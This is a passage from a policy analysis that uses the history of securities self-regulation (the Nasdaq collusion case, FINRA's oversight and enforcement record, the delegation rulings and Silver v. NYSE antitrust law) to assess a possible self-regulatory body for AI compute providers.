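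| Violation | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to trade at a posted price | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Quoting too wide a spread | 4 | 17 | 19 | 65 | 44 |
| Reporting trades late or wrongly | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

The SEC attributed the 1995 increases in the first and last rows to the NASD learning that the SEC was concerned about those rules. The rule on wide spreads, in the middle row, partly backfired because it gave dealers another reason to discourage each other from narrowing their spreads. It required each dealer's spread to be no more than 125% of the average of the three narrowest in the stock, so if a few dealers narrowed theirs, the others could be forced to follow.

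### Orders and settlements

On 8 August 1996 the SEC (1996) censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. In place of a fine, the NASD committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and enforcement. It also had to:

- ban coordination among dealers explicitly, and build a record of every order from receipt to execution so that staff could detect it;
- give the public and other groups more seats on its boards and committees;
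- protect its staff from members' commercial interests, and appoint professional hearing officers for disciplinary cases;
- set objective standards for admitting members;
- create an internal audit office that reported only to the board, and pay an independent consultant to check its compliance with the order.

Under the settlement, the district committees also lost their power to decide which cases to bring. Industry members kept a majority on hearing panels, where their knowledge of trading was useful.

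The SEC could impose terms like these only because Congress had given it more options in 1975. Before then it could do little to a negligent SRO apart from changing its rules or ending its registration. A government agency supervising compute providers would need similar intermediate penalties, because closing a negligent SRO would also end its safety checks.

The dealers faced separate cases. The Justice Department (1996) took more than 225 depositions and sued 24 firms under antitrust law in July 1996. It found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers. The firms settled without a fine and, according to CBS News, agreed to improve their compliance procedures and record some of their traders' calls.

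Investors had also sued. The Los Angeles Times' *30 Brokerages Agree to Pay $1 Billion to Settle Class-Action Suit* reported that thirty firms agreed in December 1997 to pay about $910 million, on top of $98.9 million from six others. Lawyers called it the largest civil antitrust settlement in history. PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Settlement Checks Are In the Mail* (2000) reported a final total of $1.027 billion, for about 1.25 million claimants who had traded any of 1,659 securities between May 1989 and July 1996. The firms denied wrongdoing. In January 1999 the SEC (1999) fined 28 firms more than $26 million in total and suspended 51 people for fraud and other violations, mostly in market making.

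The private lawsuits cost the dealers about forty times as much as the SEC's fines. Investors could bring these lawsuits because price-fixing was already illegal and they could estimate what it had cost them. People put at risk by a badly tested AI model would often have neither a clear legal violation to sue over nor a loss they could estimate, so a provider SRO that neglected its job might not face private lawsuits in addition to government enforcement.

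### Was it collusion?

Many economists doubted that Nasdaq dealers had colluded. The Financial Economists Roundtable's *Statement on The Structure of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (1995) argued that collusion usually requires few firms and high barriers to entry. As many as 60 dealers traded the most active Nasdaq stocks, and any securities firm with enough capital could join them by notifying Nasdaq. The Roundtable agreed that Nasdaq spreads were substantially wider than those of comparable NYSE stocks, and that differences between the companies did not explain the gap. It attributed the gap to features of the market's design, such as brokers' arrangements to send orders to favoured dealers.

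Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, developed that last point. A broker could send its customers' orders to any dealer that promised to match the best price posted by any dealer. A dealer that improved its quote might therefore win no extra business, and would reduce the profit on the orders it already received. Dealers could thus keep spreads wide without colluding. Godek found that a stock's price, trading volume, volatility and size correctly predicted whether dealers avoided odd eighths for 87% of 2,486 Nasdaq stocks, compared with 66% for guessing that they always did. The market as a whole also did not change suddenly in May 1994. Among 2,182 stocks, the number with frequent odd-eighth quotes rose only from 811 in May to 834 in June, in line with the earlier trend, although it reached 1,005 by December.

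The SEC's evidence answers part of this. Dealers tend to keep wide spreads in stocks that are expensive, volatile or thinly traded, and the convention applied to stocks with wide dealer spreads. Godek's model would therefore predict the pattern well even if dealers were enforcing a rule. The contrast with Instinet is less decisive than it looks, because dealers there could win trades by offering the best price, so Godek's theory also predicts more competition there. But if improving a quote brought no business, dealers should not have needed to telephone each other to stop it.

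Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, gave a theoretical reply to the argument about numbers. In their model, competition among dealers does not necessarily push spreads down to cost when prices move in fixed steps, and avoiding odd eighths can help dealers coordinate on a wider spread. Christie and Schultz (1999), in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, studied 67 stocks whose dealers had started using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers had stopped. Many of the switches took a day or less and came with large changes in spreads, which gradual changes in a company's circumstances would not easily produce.

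Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes*, followed 472 stocks that moved from Nasdaq to the NYSE or the American Stock Exchange. Spreads fell much further for stocks whose Nasdaq dealers had avoided odd eighths, which suggests that the old spreads had been artificially wide. Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, repeated the test with more stocks and traced the difference to 21 thinly traded ones with very wide spreads. Many of the stocks whose dealers had not avoided odd eighths started with spreads of an eighth, which could not narrow further. Barclay was a consultant to the investors who were suing. The NASD had hired Benston in 1995 to review the original research but did not fund his 2007 paper, which the *Journal of Financial Economics* rejected.

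How much the convention cost investors is therefore still debatable. But the NASD failed as a regulator whether or not the scheme worked, because even Benston accepted that some dealers had apparently tried to fix prices, and the NASD had enough evidence of pressure on dealers in 1990 to investigate.

### The NYSE specialists

The NYSE had used Nasdaq's wide spreads as a selling point, but it had a similar conflict of interest. Its members owned it, and they included the specialists, the firms that ran trading on its floor. Each stock had one specialist firm, which matched customers' orders and was supposed to trade for itself only when customers could not trade with each other. If one customer was selling 1,000 shares at $20.00 and another would pay $20.05, the specialist was supposed to match them. Some specialists instead bought the shares at $20.00, sold them at $20.05 and kept the $50,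 a practice called interpositioning. They also traded ahead of customers, for example by selling their own shares before a customer's and leaving the customer with a lower price. The economist Hans Stoll, whom Pollock quotes in *What Financial Trading Systems Tell Us About Markets*, traced the problem to the discretion that specialists had because trades were not automatic.

The NYSE and the SEC began investigating in 2003. In March 2004 five of the largest specialist firms agreed to pay about $242 million in penalties and repayments. In April 2005 the SEC censured the NYSE itself for failing to police its specialists between 1999 and 2003. The exchange did not admit or deny the findings, but agreed to set aside $20 million for outside audits of its regulatory work. Specialists on other exchanges had done much the same. InvestmentNews' *SEC settles with 14 firms on trading charges* (2009)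 reported penalties of nearly $70 million for trades made between 1999 and 2005.

The misconduct at the NYSE came after the SEC had published a detailed account of how the NASD failed. The NYSE could have learned from it, but its specialists were still members and owners of the exchange that was supposed to discipline them.

### Separating the market from its regulator

By early 1996 the NASD had divided its two jobs, as the Rudman panel had recommended. One new subsidiary, NASD Regulation, took over enforcement, while another ran Nasdaq. Half the directors of each came from outside the industry, and outsiders gained a majority on the parent's board. The NYSE's chairman, Richard Grasso, resigned in September 2003 over a pay package of about $140 million. The board that approved it had included heads of firms that the exchange regulated. The NYSE then adopted an independent board and had its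 chief regulator report to the directors instead of to the chief executive.

The NASD began selling its Nasdaq shares in 2000, and Nasdaq applied to become an exchange in March 2001. The SEC approved the application in January 2006 (*In the Matter of the Application of the Nasdaq Stock Market LLC*). Two months later the NYSE became part of a publicly traded company. For-profit ownership further weakened the dealers' control, but the exchanges now had shareholders who wanted them to keep costs down and attract business.

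In July 2007 the NASD merged with the part of the NYSE that regulated member firms to form FINRA. Until then, large brokers had answered to two regulators with overlapping rules. FINRA does not own a stock exchange, so it has no listings to lose when it disciplines a broker.

It is hard to tell how much separation improved enforcement, because so much else changed at once. NASD cases against large firms increased in 1995, before the split, while members still had a majority on the board. Eisenbeiss found that spreads in Microsoft and Cisco narrowed after January 1997, but attributed this to new SEC rules on handling orders. Those rules let investors' orders compete with dealers' quotes and made dealers show the public the better prices they had offered on some private systems.

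Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found signs that anticompetitive quoting continued after the new rules took effect, and argued that dealers competed harder when they could post prices anonymously because their rivals could not retaliate. Separation also created a new problem. According to Investment Executive, a later SEC report found that Nasdaq employees had noticed suspicious trading by an NASD member and had not told NASD Regulation. A provider self-regulator with its own staff and independent directors would run the same risk, since the first people to notice a developer's unusual use of chips would probably work for the cloud company. The self-regulator would need a rule requiring providers to report what they saw.

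## FINRA under government supervision

FINRA, the brokers' regulator formed in 2007, is the closest working model for a self-regulator of compute providers. Several recent court cases concern whether Congress may give a private body so much power over an industry, and their outcome would affect any regulator modeled on FINRA.

### Members, money and governors

Nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public has to belong to FINRA, while no single cloud company has that kind of coverage. From the mid-1960s, a firm could stay out of the NASD and answer directly to the SEC instead, but Congress ended that option in 1983 with the SEC's support. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* describes FINRA as the only association of its kind, so a firm it expels has no other to join.

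FINRA's members fund it through fees that depend mainly on a firm's revenue, staff and trading. Money from fines goes into a separate account, and FINRA reports each year on how it spends that money. A regulator funded by its members has a reason to keep the largest ones happy. Compulsory membership weakens that reason, because an unhappy broker cannot take its fees elsewhere, whereas General Motors could threaten to move its listing.

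FINRA's by-laws require more governors from outside the industry than from inside it, a principle carried over from the NASD's reforms of the 1990s. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with small firms choosing three, mid-sized firms one and large firms three. Neither the President nor the SEC appoints anyone to the board.

### From examination to appeal

FINRA's staff examine each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. A firm and its employees must hand over any records the staff ask for and answer their questions. FINRA cannot use the police to force a firm to comply, but it can bar people from the industry for refusing, and usually does. Compute providers could write a similar right of inspection into their contracts with developers, though their power to enforce it would depend on how much a developer needed their chips.

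Most cases end in a settlement. If a broker contests the charges, a FINRA hearing officer normally decides the case with two people from the industry. The losing side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, and the broker can then appeal to the SEC.

The process can be slow. In December 2023, in a case against Southeast Investments, a brokerage in Charlotte, North Carolina, and one of its brokers, Frank Black, the SEC upheld $73,500 in fines for failing to keep and supervise business emails. It sent other charges back to FINRA's council, which dismissed some of them eighteen months later, in June 2025 (FINRA, 2025).

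### Section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act

Section 19 gives the SEC control over an SRO's rules and sanctions. To change a rule, FINRA files a proposal, which the SEC publishes for comment. The SEC then has 45 days to approve the proposal, reject it or open formal proceedings, and it can extend that deadline. If it opens proceedings, the whole review can take 240 days. The SEC must approve a rule that is consistent with the Act even if it would have preferred a different one. Some changes, including most fee changes, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative, using the same power that it exceeded with its shareholder voting rule.

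FINRA must report every final disciplinary sanction to the SEC. The broker has 30 days to ask for a review, and the SEC can also review a case on its own initiative. The SEC decides for itself whether the evidence supports FINRA's findings, and it can cancel or reduce a sanction that it considers excessive or oppressive. It cannot increase a sanction, so the review protects brokers from harsh decisions but does not help investors when FINRA is too lenient.

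The SEC has other tools for dealing with leniency by FINRA. It can investigate and sue brokers itself, take over the enforcement of a rule from FINRA, remove FINRA's governors for cause, and end FINRA's registration. A federal appeals court described these powers in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026), a case about horseracing, and compared them with the weaker powers of another agency.

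### The shotgun behind the door

The SEC did not start with all these powers. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left the exchanges largely to govern themselves, and the Maloney Act of 1938 applied the same approach to dealers who traded elsewhere. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, wanted exchanges to take the lead in regulation. In a speech that the Cato Institute quotes, he said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", loaded and ready but, with luck, never used.

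In the late 1960s, trading grew faster than brokers' back offices could process it, and many firms failed. The exchanges had not prevented this, and they still fixed the commissions their members charged. Congress responded in 1975 with amendments that created most of the present system. Exchanges now needed the SEC's approval before changing most of their rules. The SEC could now review their disciplinary decisions, as it already could for the NASD, and it gained more power to write and enforce its own rules.

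The Cato Institute argues that self-regulation tends to turn into federal administration because a private body that can shut a firm out of its industry has to offer fair procedures and answer to public officials. Each new approval or appeal makes the body slower and more like the agency it was meant to replace. Without those controls, though, it would exercise public power with too little accountability.

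The history fits this argument fairly well, although Congress and the SEC usually stepped in after a specific failure, such as the NASD's failure to police the Nasdaq dealers. The Cato Institute accepts that some of the added control was justified. Government control is also incomplete, since FINRA still drafts its own rules and conducts its own examinations. A self-regulator for compute providers might begin with more freedom than FINRA has now, but it would probably lose some of it after its first serious mistake.

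### What FINRA's enforcement numbers show

FINRA's *Key Statistics* gives these totals for its disciplinary work:

| Year | New disciplinary actions | Fines and disgorgement ($ million) | Restitution ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 808 | 60.7 | 25.2 |
| 2021 | 782 | 97.9 | 47.0 |
| 2022 | 743 | 64.4 | 26.2 |
| 2023 | 610 | 103.2 | 7.5 |
| 2024 | 730 | 75.6 | 24.0 |

Disgorgement takes away the profit from a violation, while restitution compensates customers. FINRA expelled four firms in 2024, or about one in 800 of its members. Most of those members are small enough that losing one has little effect on the market. A self-regulator of compute providers would have far fewer members, and it could hardly expel Amazon without cutting off much of the supply of compute.

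The law firm Eversheds Sutherland's own, lower count was 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 the year before, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Total sanctions nevertheless rose by 77% to $154 million. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* reported that fines increased from $59 million to $75 million, while restitution fell from $23 million to about $15 million. Most of the increase in total sanctions must therefore have come from disgorgement. The number of fines of $1 million or more fell from 15 to ten.

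It is hard to say whether fewer cases mean weaker enforcement. Brian Rubin, a partner at Eversheds Sutherland, suggested in Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* that FINRA was putting more weight on fixing problems than on punishing them. A strong stock market also tends to produce fewer complaints, and there are fewer brokers to discipline. But InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026) quoted an analysis calling the figures "a significant reining-in" of enforcement. Executives of small brokerages complained that FINRA still targeted firms like theirs, which cannot afford to fight back. Small brokers had made a similar complaint about the NASD in the 1990s.

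### Brokers who offend again

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, measured how often brokers and other financial advisers break the rules. They used BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, to follow about 1.2 million people who worked in the industry between 2005 and 2015. They counted advisers as having a record of misconduct if, for example, a customer had won or settled a complaint against them, a regulator had punished them, or an employer had dismissed them over allegations of wrongdoing. The measure is imperfect because some settled complaints may have had little merit.

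About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those had more than one offence. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more offenders than usual.

A broker dismissed for misconduct can look for a less strict firm, just as a developer refused by one cloud company can look for a less strict provider. Only FINRA or the SEC can keep someone out of the whole industry, and the study suggests that they let many repeat offenders stay. In 2021 FINRA adopted a rule that can make firms with unusually bad records set money aside or accept other restrictions. A self-regulator of compute providers might similarly ask members to limit a developer's access to chips after a first violation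 and refuse service only after a second.

### The Madoff and Stanford frauds

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran a brokerage firm that the NASD and then FINRA examined regularly. The firm also managed money for clients and paid earlier investors with new investors' money. When Madoff confessed in December 2008, clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. Two months later, the SEC accused Allen Stanford of a fraud of about $8 billion involving certificates of deposit from a bank in Antigua, which a broker regulated by FINRA had sold to Americans.

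FINRA's board appointed a committee to find out what its examiners had missed. The committee reported in September 2009 that the NASD had received credible warnings about Stanford's certificates from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Staff did not pursue them properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities and so under their authority. FINRA had no authority over Madoff's work as an investment adviser, but its examiners had come across facts that they should have followed up. The committee recommended a dedicated fraud unit and more training. It also recommended that FINRA be given authority over investment advisers, but Congress never granted it.

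Both frauds fell near the edge of FINRA's jurisdiction, and its examiners tended not to look beyond it. Inspectors of rented compute could make the same mistake by checking a developer's training run on a member's chips but ignoring what the developer does with the finished model in its own data centre.

The SEC, a direct regulator, did no better than FINRA. Its inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had never competently investigated them. In 2010, the inspector general reported that SEC examiners in Fort Worth had suspected since 1997 that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme. The SEC had all the legal authority that FINRA lacked, so wider jurisdiction alone would probably not have stopped either fraud.

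### How far Congress can delegate

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal law and the President the power to enforce it. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body can use government power only if it is subordinate to an agency that supervises it. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set binding hours and wages for the rest. Four years later it upheld a replacement law that let producers propose coal prices but left the decision to federal officials.

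The Court returned to the subject in 2025, in a case about a private company that helps run a federal telephone subsidy. The company estimates costs, and the Federal Communications Commission uses its estimates to decide how much telephone companies must contribute. Critics said the agency rubber-stamped the company's work (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Court replied that it was enough if the company's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, even if the agency gave it readily.

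This doctrine would affect a self-regulator whose decisions had legal force, and perhaps a private body that issued safety certificates developers were legally required to hold. It would not affect a cloud company that refused a customer under its own contract, because that is an ordinary private decision.

### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

In 2019 FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. In March 2022 a hearing panel ordered the firm to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and imposed a permanent bar. Alpine appealed within FINRA, and that October it also sued in federal court. In April 2023, while the appeal was pending, FINRA began a fast-track proceeding to expel the firm. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, FINRA had concluded that Alpine had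 violated a cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and charged over $4 million in unreasonable fees.

Alpine argued that FINRA was unconstitutional whether or not it was part of the government. If FINRA was private, it had too much government power with too little supervision. If it was a government body, the Constitution required the hearing officers who decide its cases to be formally appointed, and they had not been.

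The federal appeals court in Washington gave Alpine a narrow victory in November 2024, holding that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court reasoned that expulsion would force Alpine to close its securities business and that a later victory at the SEC could not undo the damage. All three judges agreed on this point, but Judge Justin Walker would also have stopped the fast-track proceeding altogether.

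In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case, and FINRA moved to change its rules so that a fast-track expulsion would have to wait for SEC review. In April 2026 District Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's lawsuit after finding that FINRA was a private body subordinate to the SEC. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reported that Alpine's claim to a jury trial would have to go directly to an appeals court. Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

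Under the ruling, a self-regulator that Congress set up to control access to compute might not be able to cut off a developer's chips until the supervising agency had reviewed the decision. Losing the chips could destroy the developer's business, as expulsion would have destroyed Alpine's. But a cutoff would be most useful when a dangerous training run was already under way, and the review would delay it. Congress could let the agency itself order an immediate suspension and hold the hearing afterwards, as Nasdaq does in urgent cases.

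### Jury trials and compulsory membership

FINRA barred Eric Smith for life for misleading investors, although he had never personally registered with it. He owned most of a company that controlled a FINRA member. In March 2026 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati upheld the bar because Smith had not raised his constitutional claims before the SEC. Quinn Emanuel reports that the majority thought he might otherwise have been entitled to a jury under a 2024 Supreme Court decision that limited the SEC's use of its own judges.

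In a separate opinion, Judge Eric Murphy questioned the traditional defence of self-regulation, which is that brokers agree to its procedures when they join. Brokers in the nineteenth century could choose whether to join an exchange, but since 1983 they have had to join an association or leave the business. Murphy doubted that Congress could make people give up a constitutional right as a condition of working. Compulsory membership, which gives FINRA its coverage, is therefore also one of its main legal weaknesses.

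Boustead Securities, Sutter Securities and their chief executive sued FINRA in April 2026, after it had filed a disciplinary complaint against them. They allege that FINRA told Nasdaq not to approve share offerings that Boustead was managing, even before it filed the complaint. Once the complaint was public, the firm that processed Sutter's trades ended its relationship with Sutter. If these allegations are true, other companies refused service long before anyone had ruled on the charges. Cloud companies might react the same way to an accusation against a developer, so any scheme that relies on them to enforce certificates should require them to keep serving a developer until its certificate has expired or been revoked.

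### The horseracing cases

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 set up a private authority, modelled on FINRA and supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to write and enforce rules on doping and racetrack safety. At first the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the Act and could not question the authority's policy choices, such as those on horseshoes. The federal appeals court in New Orleans held this unconstitutional in 2022, and within weeks Congress gave the FTC the power to change the authority's rules, much as the SEC can change FINRA's. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* notes that all three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have accepted it.

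They disagree about enforcement. In June 2026 the New Orleans court struck down the authority's enforcement powers because it could investigate, search, fine and sue without the FTC's permission. The FTC could review a fine only after the authority had investigated and imposed it. Duncan's opinion compares this to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines later. Most people would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law.

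The opinion also gives the example of a veterinarian who had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer. The authority's investigators searched the trailer, fined the vet $5,000 and imposed a 14-month ban, although the vet had bought the substance before it was banned and never tried to use it on a horse. An administrative judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to hear a further appeal.

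The appeals court in Cincinnati reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) quotes Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton, who wrote that the authority "yields to FTC supervision". The court reasoned that the FTC could use its power over the rules to control the authority's enforcement. Oklahoma and other states asked the Supreme Court in May 2026 to review the decision, and the New Orleans court put its own ruling on hold.

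The New Orleans court said that FINRA was different because the SEC has much stronger powers over it, but did not say whether FINRA itself was constitutional. A law setting up a self-regulator for compute would be safest if it gave a government agency all the same powers over that body. Even the stricter court might then accept the law, though nobody can be sure until the Supreme Court decides.

### A supervisor the President can dismiss

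On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect FTC commissioners from dismissal by the President. The 6–3 decision overturned *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the ruling allows the President to remove the heads of most independent agencies at will, although the Court treated the Federal Reserve separately. The SEC's founding statute never expressly protected its commissioners from dismissal, but courts had long assumed they had similar protection.

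The ruling makes the supervising agency more responsive to the White House and therefore a less independent check. A President who favoured one AI developer could dismiss commissioners who backed a decision to cut off that developer's compute. The President still cannot dismiss FINRA's governors, and the SEC needs a good reason to remove one. A private self-regulator may now be better protected from political pressure than the agency that supervises it, but its critics regard that protection as a constitutional defect.

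### Unaccountable, or better than the alternative

Morgan (2026) makes the case against FINRA in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group. Morgan argues that because FINRA enforces federal law, the people who run its examinations and write its rules should be officers appointed as the Constitution requires. On this view, stronger SEC review cannot solve the problem. But a FINRA whose senior staff were all government officers would be close to an ordinary agency, so the argument leaves little room for any self-regulation.

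The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports the model, arguing that a regulator funded by its members can pay for specialists and testing without waiting for Congress to appropriate money. It also accepts that the government should have the final say over binding rules and serious penalties.

The best evidence for self-regulatory organizations (SROs) comes from investment advisers, whom the SEC regulates without one. SEC staff told Congress in January 2011 that they had examined only about 9% of registered advisers in the previous year, which is less than one visit every eleven years for the average adviser. The rate later rose to around 15%, or roughly one visit every seven years, compared with at least one every four years for FINRA's members. Members' fees clearly pay for more inspections. It is less certain that those inspections uncover more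 misconduct, since FINRA and the NASD examined Madoff's firm for years without finding the fraud.

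## Silver v. New York Stock Exchange and the law on joint refusals to serve

A self-regulator for compute providers would work by getting competing providers to refuse the same customer. Under American antitrust law, an agreement to do this is called a group boycott, and everyone who joins can be liable for damages. In 1963 the U.S. Supreme Court decided how far that law applies to a self-regulator, in a case about a stock exchange that had ordered its members to cut off two small Texas firms.

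### The private wires

Harold Silver started a firm in Dallas in 1955 to trade municipal bonds, and in June 1958 he added a second that traded company shares outside the exchanges. That market had no trading floor, so dealers learned prices by constantly contacting one another, and private telephone wires let them do so instantly. Silver's second firm arranged wires to ten members of the New York Stock Exchange, whose rules required members to get its approval before connecting an outsider. The exchange gave temporary approval that summer. It also supplied a ticker, a machine that printed prices from its floor.

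On 12 February 1959 the exchange's staff withdrew their approval without warning Silver. Members had to disconnect the wires, and by the beginning of March the firms had lost the ticker too. Silver telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why, but officials repeatedly told him that the exchange did not disclose its reasons. Silver said that the firms could no longer get quotations quickly and that the exchange's disapproval damaged their reputation. The share-trading firm soon closed and the bond firm shrank.

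Silver sued that April. The trial judge ruled that the exchange had organised an illegal boycott, but an appeals court ruled that securities law exempted the exchange from antitrust law altogether. Silver died before the case reached the Supreme Court, which rejected the exemption and found the exchange liable by seven votes to two.

### Why the exchange had only partial shelter

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as "per se" violations, without weighing these effects. Justice Arthur Goldberg, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, held that cutting Silver's wires would ordinarily have been a per se violation, because the exchange and its members had together taken away a service that his firms needed to compete.

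The members' refusal to serve was joint even though the exchange's staff had chosen the target and the members had only followed instructions, because they had agreed to obey such instructions when they joined. Compute providers that formed an SRO would be in the same position. Joining it would count as the agreement, even if its staff later decided every case independently.

The exchange relied on the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which required it to discipline its members and protect investors. Goldberg accepted that this duty covered members' dealings with outsiders. A member that traded with an underfunded or dishonest firm could harm its own customers, so a rule on private wires was a legitimate part of self-regulation.

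But the Act contained no express exemption from antitrust law. The Court would infer one only where the Act could not work without it, and then "only to the minimum extent necessary". At the time, the SEC could change an exchange's rules but could not review how the exchange applied them in a particular case. If an exchange used a sound rule to hurt a competitor, no agency could correct the abuse, so the Court held that antitrust law applied.

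### Why the missing hearing decided the case

The Court never considered whether the exchange had good reasons for cutting off Silver. Although the exchange disclosed most of its reasons during the lawsuit, Goldberg held that the 1934 Act did not protect it because it had refused to explain the charges or let Silver answer them. Keeping the charges secret did nothing to protect investors, and a hearing might have exposed a mistake or an improper motive. Hearings were also practical, since the exchange already gave them to its own members.

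In dissent, Justice Potter Stewart objected that the ruling would let a proven swindler collect damages from an exchange that had skipped the hearing. Stewart would have protected any action an exchange took in good faith to carry out its duty, and thought an exchange might sometimes need to act quickly to maintain public confidence. Goldberg replied that an exchange could arrange a prompt hearing, and that the SEC could ask a court to stop illegal conduct.

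Goldberg's answer would be weaker for compute. The SEC could obtain an injunction only where someone was breaking securities law, and a reckless training run may not break any law. Stewart's worry about speed would be serious without a supervising agency that could suspend service at once.

### How later law changed the picture

Congress largely closed the gap that Goldberg had identified. The 1975 amendments let the SEC review an exchange's disciplinary decisions and its refusals to give someone access to its services, and required fair procedures for such refusals. A firm in Silver's position today could complain to the SEC. Also in 1975, the Supreme Court held in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* that antitrust law could not reach the exchange's fixed commissions, because the SEC had the power to supervise them and was using it.

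*Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) went further. Investors accused ten investment banks of jointly making buyers of newly issued shares pay inflated commissions or promise to buy more shares later at higher prices. The Court threw out the antitrust claims even though it assumed that securities law also prohibited this conduct. It considered four questions:

1. Does a regulator have the authority to supervise the conduct?
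2. Does the regulator use that authority?
3. Would applying both sets of laws risk giving companies conflicting instructions?
4. Does the conduct lie squarely within the area that the securities laws regulate?

Banks have to cooperate to sell new shares, and lawful cooperation can look much like the illegal kind. The Court feared that juries around the country would reach different verdicts on similar conduct, and that banks would avoid useful cooperation as a result.

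Government supervision therefore gives an SRO much more protection than it did when Silver was decided. But the decision does not help companies that supervise themselves. Compute providers would pass the first two tests only after Congress had given an agency authority to supervise them and the agency had begun to use it. Congress can also rule out this kind of protection, as it did in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 by stating that antitrust law would still apply.

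The law on boycotts has also become less strict. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a purchasing cooperative had expelled an office-supplies dealer without a hearing, and the Supreme Court held that the lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal. Courts should generally condemn a boycott without further inquiry only if the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. A fair hearing does not make a boycott legal if it is illegal on other grounds. An SRO of compute providers would still need fair procedures, but those alone would not protect it.

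### Acting alone, together or under orders

A company acting alone can usually choose its customers, as the Supreme Court said in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). In a 2004 case involving the telephone company Verizon, the Court stressed that antitrust law rarely forces even a monopolist to deal with a rival. A provider that suspended a developer for breaking a safety term would therefore run little antitrust risk, although the developer might sue for breach of contract. The risk would be higher if the provider dominated its market and used the term to cripple a competitor. Google, for example, would have to explain why it had cut off a developer that was winning customers from Google's own models.

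Several providers may also adopt the same safety terms without breaking the law, as long as each decides independently. The legal risk begins when they discuss whom to refuse. A court could infer an agreement from private meetings followed by simultaneous refusals, even if nothing was written down. *Governing AI Without Agencies* recommends "carefully bounded information sharing" for this reason. It would be safer for providers to tell each other that a customer had used a false identity than to agree on how to respond.

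If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to refuse to serve any developer that had skipped a test for biological weapons risks, the facts would be close to those of Silver's case. Together they might control enough compute to cripple the developer, and Google at least would be helping to exclude a rival. A group of small neoclouds that trained no models of their own would have a better chance under the rule of reason, but their refusal would also have less effect on the developer.

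A successful plaintiff in an American antitrust case receives three times its losses, so a developer that lost $1 billion in profit could claim $3 billion. It could collect the whole amount from any one participant in the joint refusal, and federal law gives that participant no right to make the others contribute. A small neocloud could therefore be ruined for joining an agreement that larger companies had designed.

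Providers are in the safest position when a binding government order, rather than an agreement with their competitors, requires them to refuse service. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the example that Congress could prohibit cloud companies from offering access to a foreign model whose developer keeps its weights private, unless an SRO had certified the US version. The law would have to meet the constitutional limits on delegating power to private bodies, which are also an issue for FINRA, but a cloud company that followed it would not be taking part in a boycott.

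Informal encouragement from officials gives far less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known and approved of their buying programmes. The Supreme Court said that tacit approval conferred no immunity. If the White House telephoned a cloud company to ask it and its competitors to drop a developer, the company should therefore ask for a legal order.

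### When safety rules exclude rivals

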